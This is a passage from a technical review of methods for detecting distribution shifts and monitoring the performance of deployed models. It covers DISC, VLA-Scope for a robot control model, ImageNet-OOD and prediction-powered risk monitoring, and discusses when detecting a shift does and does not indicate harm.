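The variance of a set of errors doesn't depend on their order. Suppose the robot's errors are independent from step to step at home, but in a new building each error has a correlation of 0.1 with the next one in its channel. The variances and precisions can stay the same, but the average product of neighboring standardized errors rises from 0 to 0.1. Over a window of 30 steps and 64 independent channels, that average has a standard deviation of about 0.023 on familiar data, so the change is more than four standard deviations. A detector that tracks means, variances and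 correlations over time can find shifts that any one of these statistics would miss.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to images. Its method, DISC, adds noise to an image at several strengths and uses a diffusion model to remove it. At each strength, DISC compares the noisy and cleaned images on measures including pixel error, visual structure, texture and frequency content. An isolation forest trained only on ID data then turns these measurements into a score, based on how easily random splits separate an item from the rest.

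With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the average AUROC rose from 0.753 for a detector using only pixel error to 0.826 for the full set of statistics. The extra statistics improved the diffusion method, but a plain Mahalanobis distance still did better, at 0.842. On ImageNet, DISC averaged 0.740, against 0.653 for the best classifier-based detector. On tabular data, adding a check on whether the columns kept their relative order raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.86.

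The larger gain was in identifying the kind of shift. Trained on labeled examples of each kind, a small network using DISC's numbers identified the correct kind 62% of the time on ImageNet, versus 34% with the combined outputs of about ten standard detectors. Jaziri and colleagues also extend the earlier theorem about single scores, proving that such a score can fail to distinguish two new domains from each other as well as from familiar data.

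DISC has to run the diffusion model at every noise strength, so it takes much more compute than a score from a single pass. Even statistics that take little compute each need their own reference values and add another chance of a false alarm. Ten tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, can together flag up to 10% of familiar windows.

### Detectors trained on examples of the shift

If examples of a shift are available, a classifier can learn which differences matter. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, trained such a classifier for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Their data came from ten simulated tasks, with 500 familiar starting situations and 1,400 altered ones. There were seven types of alteration: background, camera position, instruction wording, lighting, image noise, object layout, and the robot's starting position.

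The detector averages the model's internal representations of the first image and of the instruction separately, then joins the two averages into a list of 8,192 numbers. A logistic regression then gives the probability that the situation is OOD. This adds about 2 milliseconds to the 179 that OpenVLA takes to choose a movement. The detector's AUROC was 0.945, compared with 0.818 for one that had only ID examples and measured the similarity to the nearest example.

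Some of this difference may come from how the two detectors scaled the features. The classifier gave the text features a very small weight, fixed during development, while the nearest-neighbor score used no such weighting.

More importantly, all seven types of alteration appeared in both the training and test data. Zhu and colleagues trained the classifier on nine tasks and tested it on the tenth, so the result shows that it can recognize a known type of shift in a new task, but not that it would detect a new type of shift.

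A linear classifier can fail on a type of alteration it wasn't trained on. Suppose every alteration in training makes the images brighter. The classifier learns to score brighter images as less familiar, so it will score unusually dark images as more familiar than ordinary ones, and its AUROC on them will be below 0.5. A nearest-neighbor distance rises whether images get brighter or darker. Researchers could test for this failure in the classifier by training on six types of alteration and testing on the seventh. ACTUS, which looks for errors in directions calculated in advance, likewise depends on knowing the family of shifts.

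Detection rates varied even among known types. At the chosen threshold, which flagged 6.2% of familiar situations, the classifier detected every changed camera position but only 61% of changed layouts.

### Detecting a shift and detecting harm

OpenVLA completed its task in 751 of the 1,400 altered situations. Changed layouts were the hardest type of shift to detect, but they also had the lowest failure rate, at 27.5%. The highest was 77.5%, for changed camera positions.

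The detector missed 216 altered situations, of which 45 (21%) ended in failure. Of the 1,184 it flagged, 51% ended in failure. The misses were less dangerous on average, but a robot that relied on this detector would have had no warning of those 45 failures. Nearly half of the correct OOD alarms would have interrupted a run that was going to succeed.

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict failure from the type of shift, the movements so far and OpenVLA's internal state. This second model's AUROC was 0.69 after 10 movements and 0.85 after 60. It needs examples of both successful and failed runs, and it has the same limitation with new types of shift.

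In image classifiers too, a shift in the input does not always harm performance. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognized it with 98% confidence. Two modern OOD detectors ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of a set of images from new classes, but ranked the zoomed version as more familiar than only about 61% of them.

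Across 13 networks, the best modern detector had an AUROC of 0.807 for recognizing the new classes, barely above the 0.798 of the classifier's plain confidence. Plain confidence was best at finding images the classifier got wrong, which include all images from new classes, with an AUROC of 0.869. A detector that reacts strongly to harmless changes isn't necessarily better at preventing mistakes.

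Agreement between models may be more useful for estimating how much a shift harms accuracy than for detecting unfamiliar data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) used it to predict accuracy on shifted data, with a rank correlation of 0.979 on microscope images of cells and 0.926 on artistic versions of ImageNet objects. A high rank correlation means the method puts accuracies in the right order, but the estimates themselves can still be wrong.

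### Monitoring performance with a few labels

Measuring harm directly requires knowing the right answers, at least for some items. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many guesses. Their monitor tracks the *risk*, meaning the average of a loss such as the error rate. In its simplest form, it works like this:

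1. A second model guesses labels for the unlabeled items, and the monitor calculates the deployed model's error rate against those guesses.
2. On the few items with true labels, it calculates the error rate twice, once against the true labels and once against the guesses.
3. It adds the difference between these two rates to the result of step 1.
4. It averages the estimates since deployment and calculates a lower confidence bound for the true average. It raises an alarm if this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original risk by more than a chosen tolerance.

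For example, suppose the error rate against the guesses is 8% on the unlabeled items. On the labeled items, it is 7% against the guesses and 12% against the true labels. The estimated error rate is then 8% + (12% − 7%) = 13%. Poor guesses make this estimate noisier but don't bias it.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is guaranteed to stay below a chosen limit, which was 25% in most of the experiments. This guarantee holds however bad the guesses are and however the data change. It requires a bounded loss, and labeled items drawn independently from the same distribution as the unlabeled ones, so it no longer applies if staff label only the cases that look odd. It also doesn't cover how quickly the monitor will detect harm.

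In the experiments, each step supplied one labeled item and 15 unlabeled ones:

| Task | Risk passes the tolerance | Alarm with labels and guesses | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The guesses therefore cut 30 to 40 steps from delays of 200 or more. On the images, a monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm during the test.

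Averaging errors since deployment can cause much longer delays. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 10,000 steps and then jumps to 30%. If the monitor allows an increase of 5 percentage points, the average takes another 3,333 steps to reach the 15% threshold, and accounting for statistical uncertainty adds to the delay. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for lasting deterioration, but other methods track the current risk.

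### When a missed domain is harmless

A model that predicts the next observation receives the true label at every step. If only prediction accuracy matters, the squared error already measures the harm from a change of domain. In that case, if the robot moves to a second warehouse and its errors stay the same, failing to detect the move does no harm.

Precision weighting can make the error a worse measure of harm. It gives the motor current nine times the weight of the vibration sensor because the current is easier to predict, whether or not it matters more to the robot's work. Averaging over 64 channels may also hide a large error in the one that controls braking.

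The same error can also have worse consequences in one domain than in another. Misjudging a stopping distance by five centimeters may be harmless in an empty warehouse but dangerous in a hospital corridor. A language model might predict the text of hospital records as well as it predicts news and still leave a drug dose out of a summary. Perplexity wouldn't reveal the omission, because it only measures how well the model predicts the records.

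The choice between the two kinds of alarm depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. A performance monitor can respond only after it detects mistakes, which is acceptable for mislabeled photographs because someone can correct them later. If a single mistake could injure someone, an alarm for unfamiliar data may be worth having even if many of the situations it flags would have ended well.
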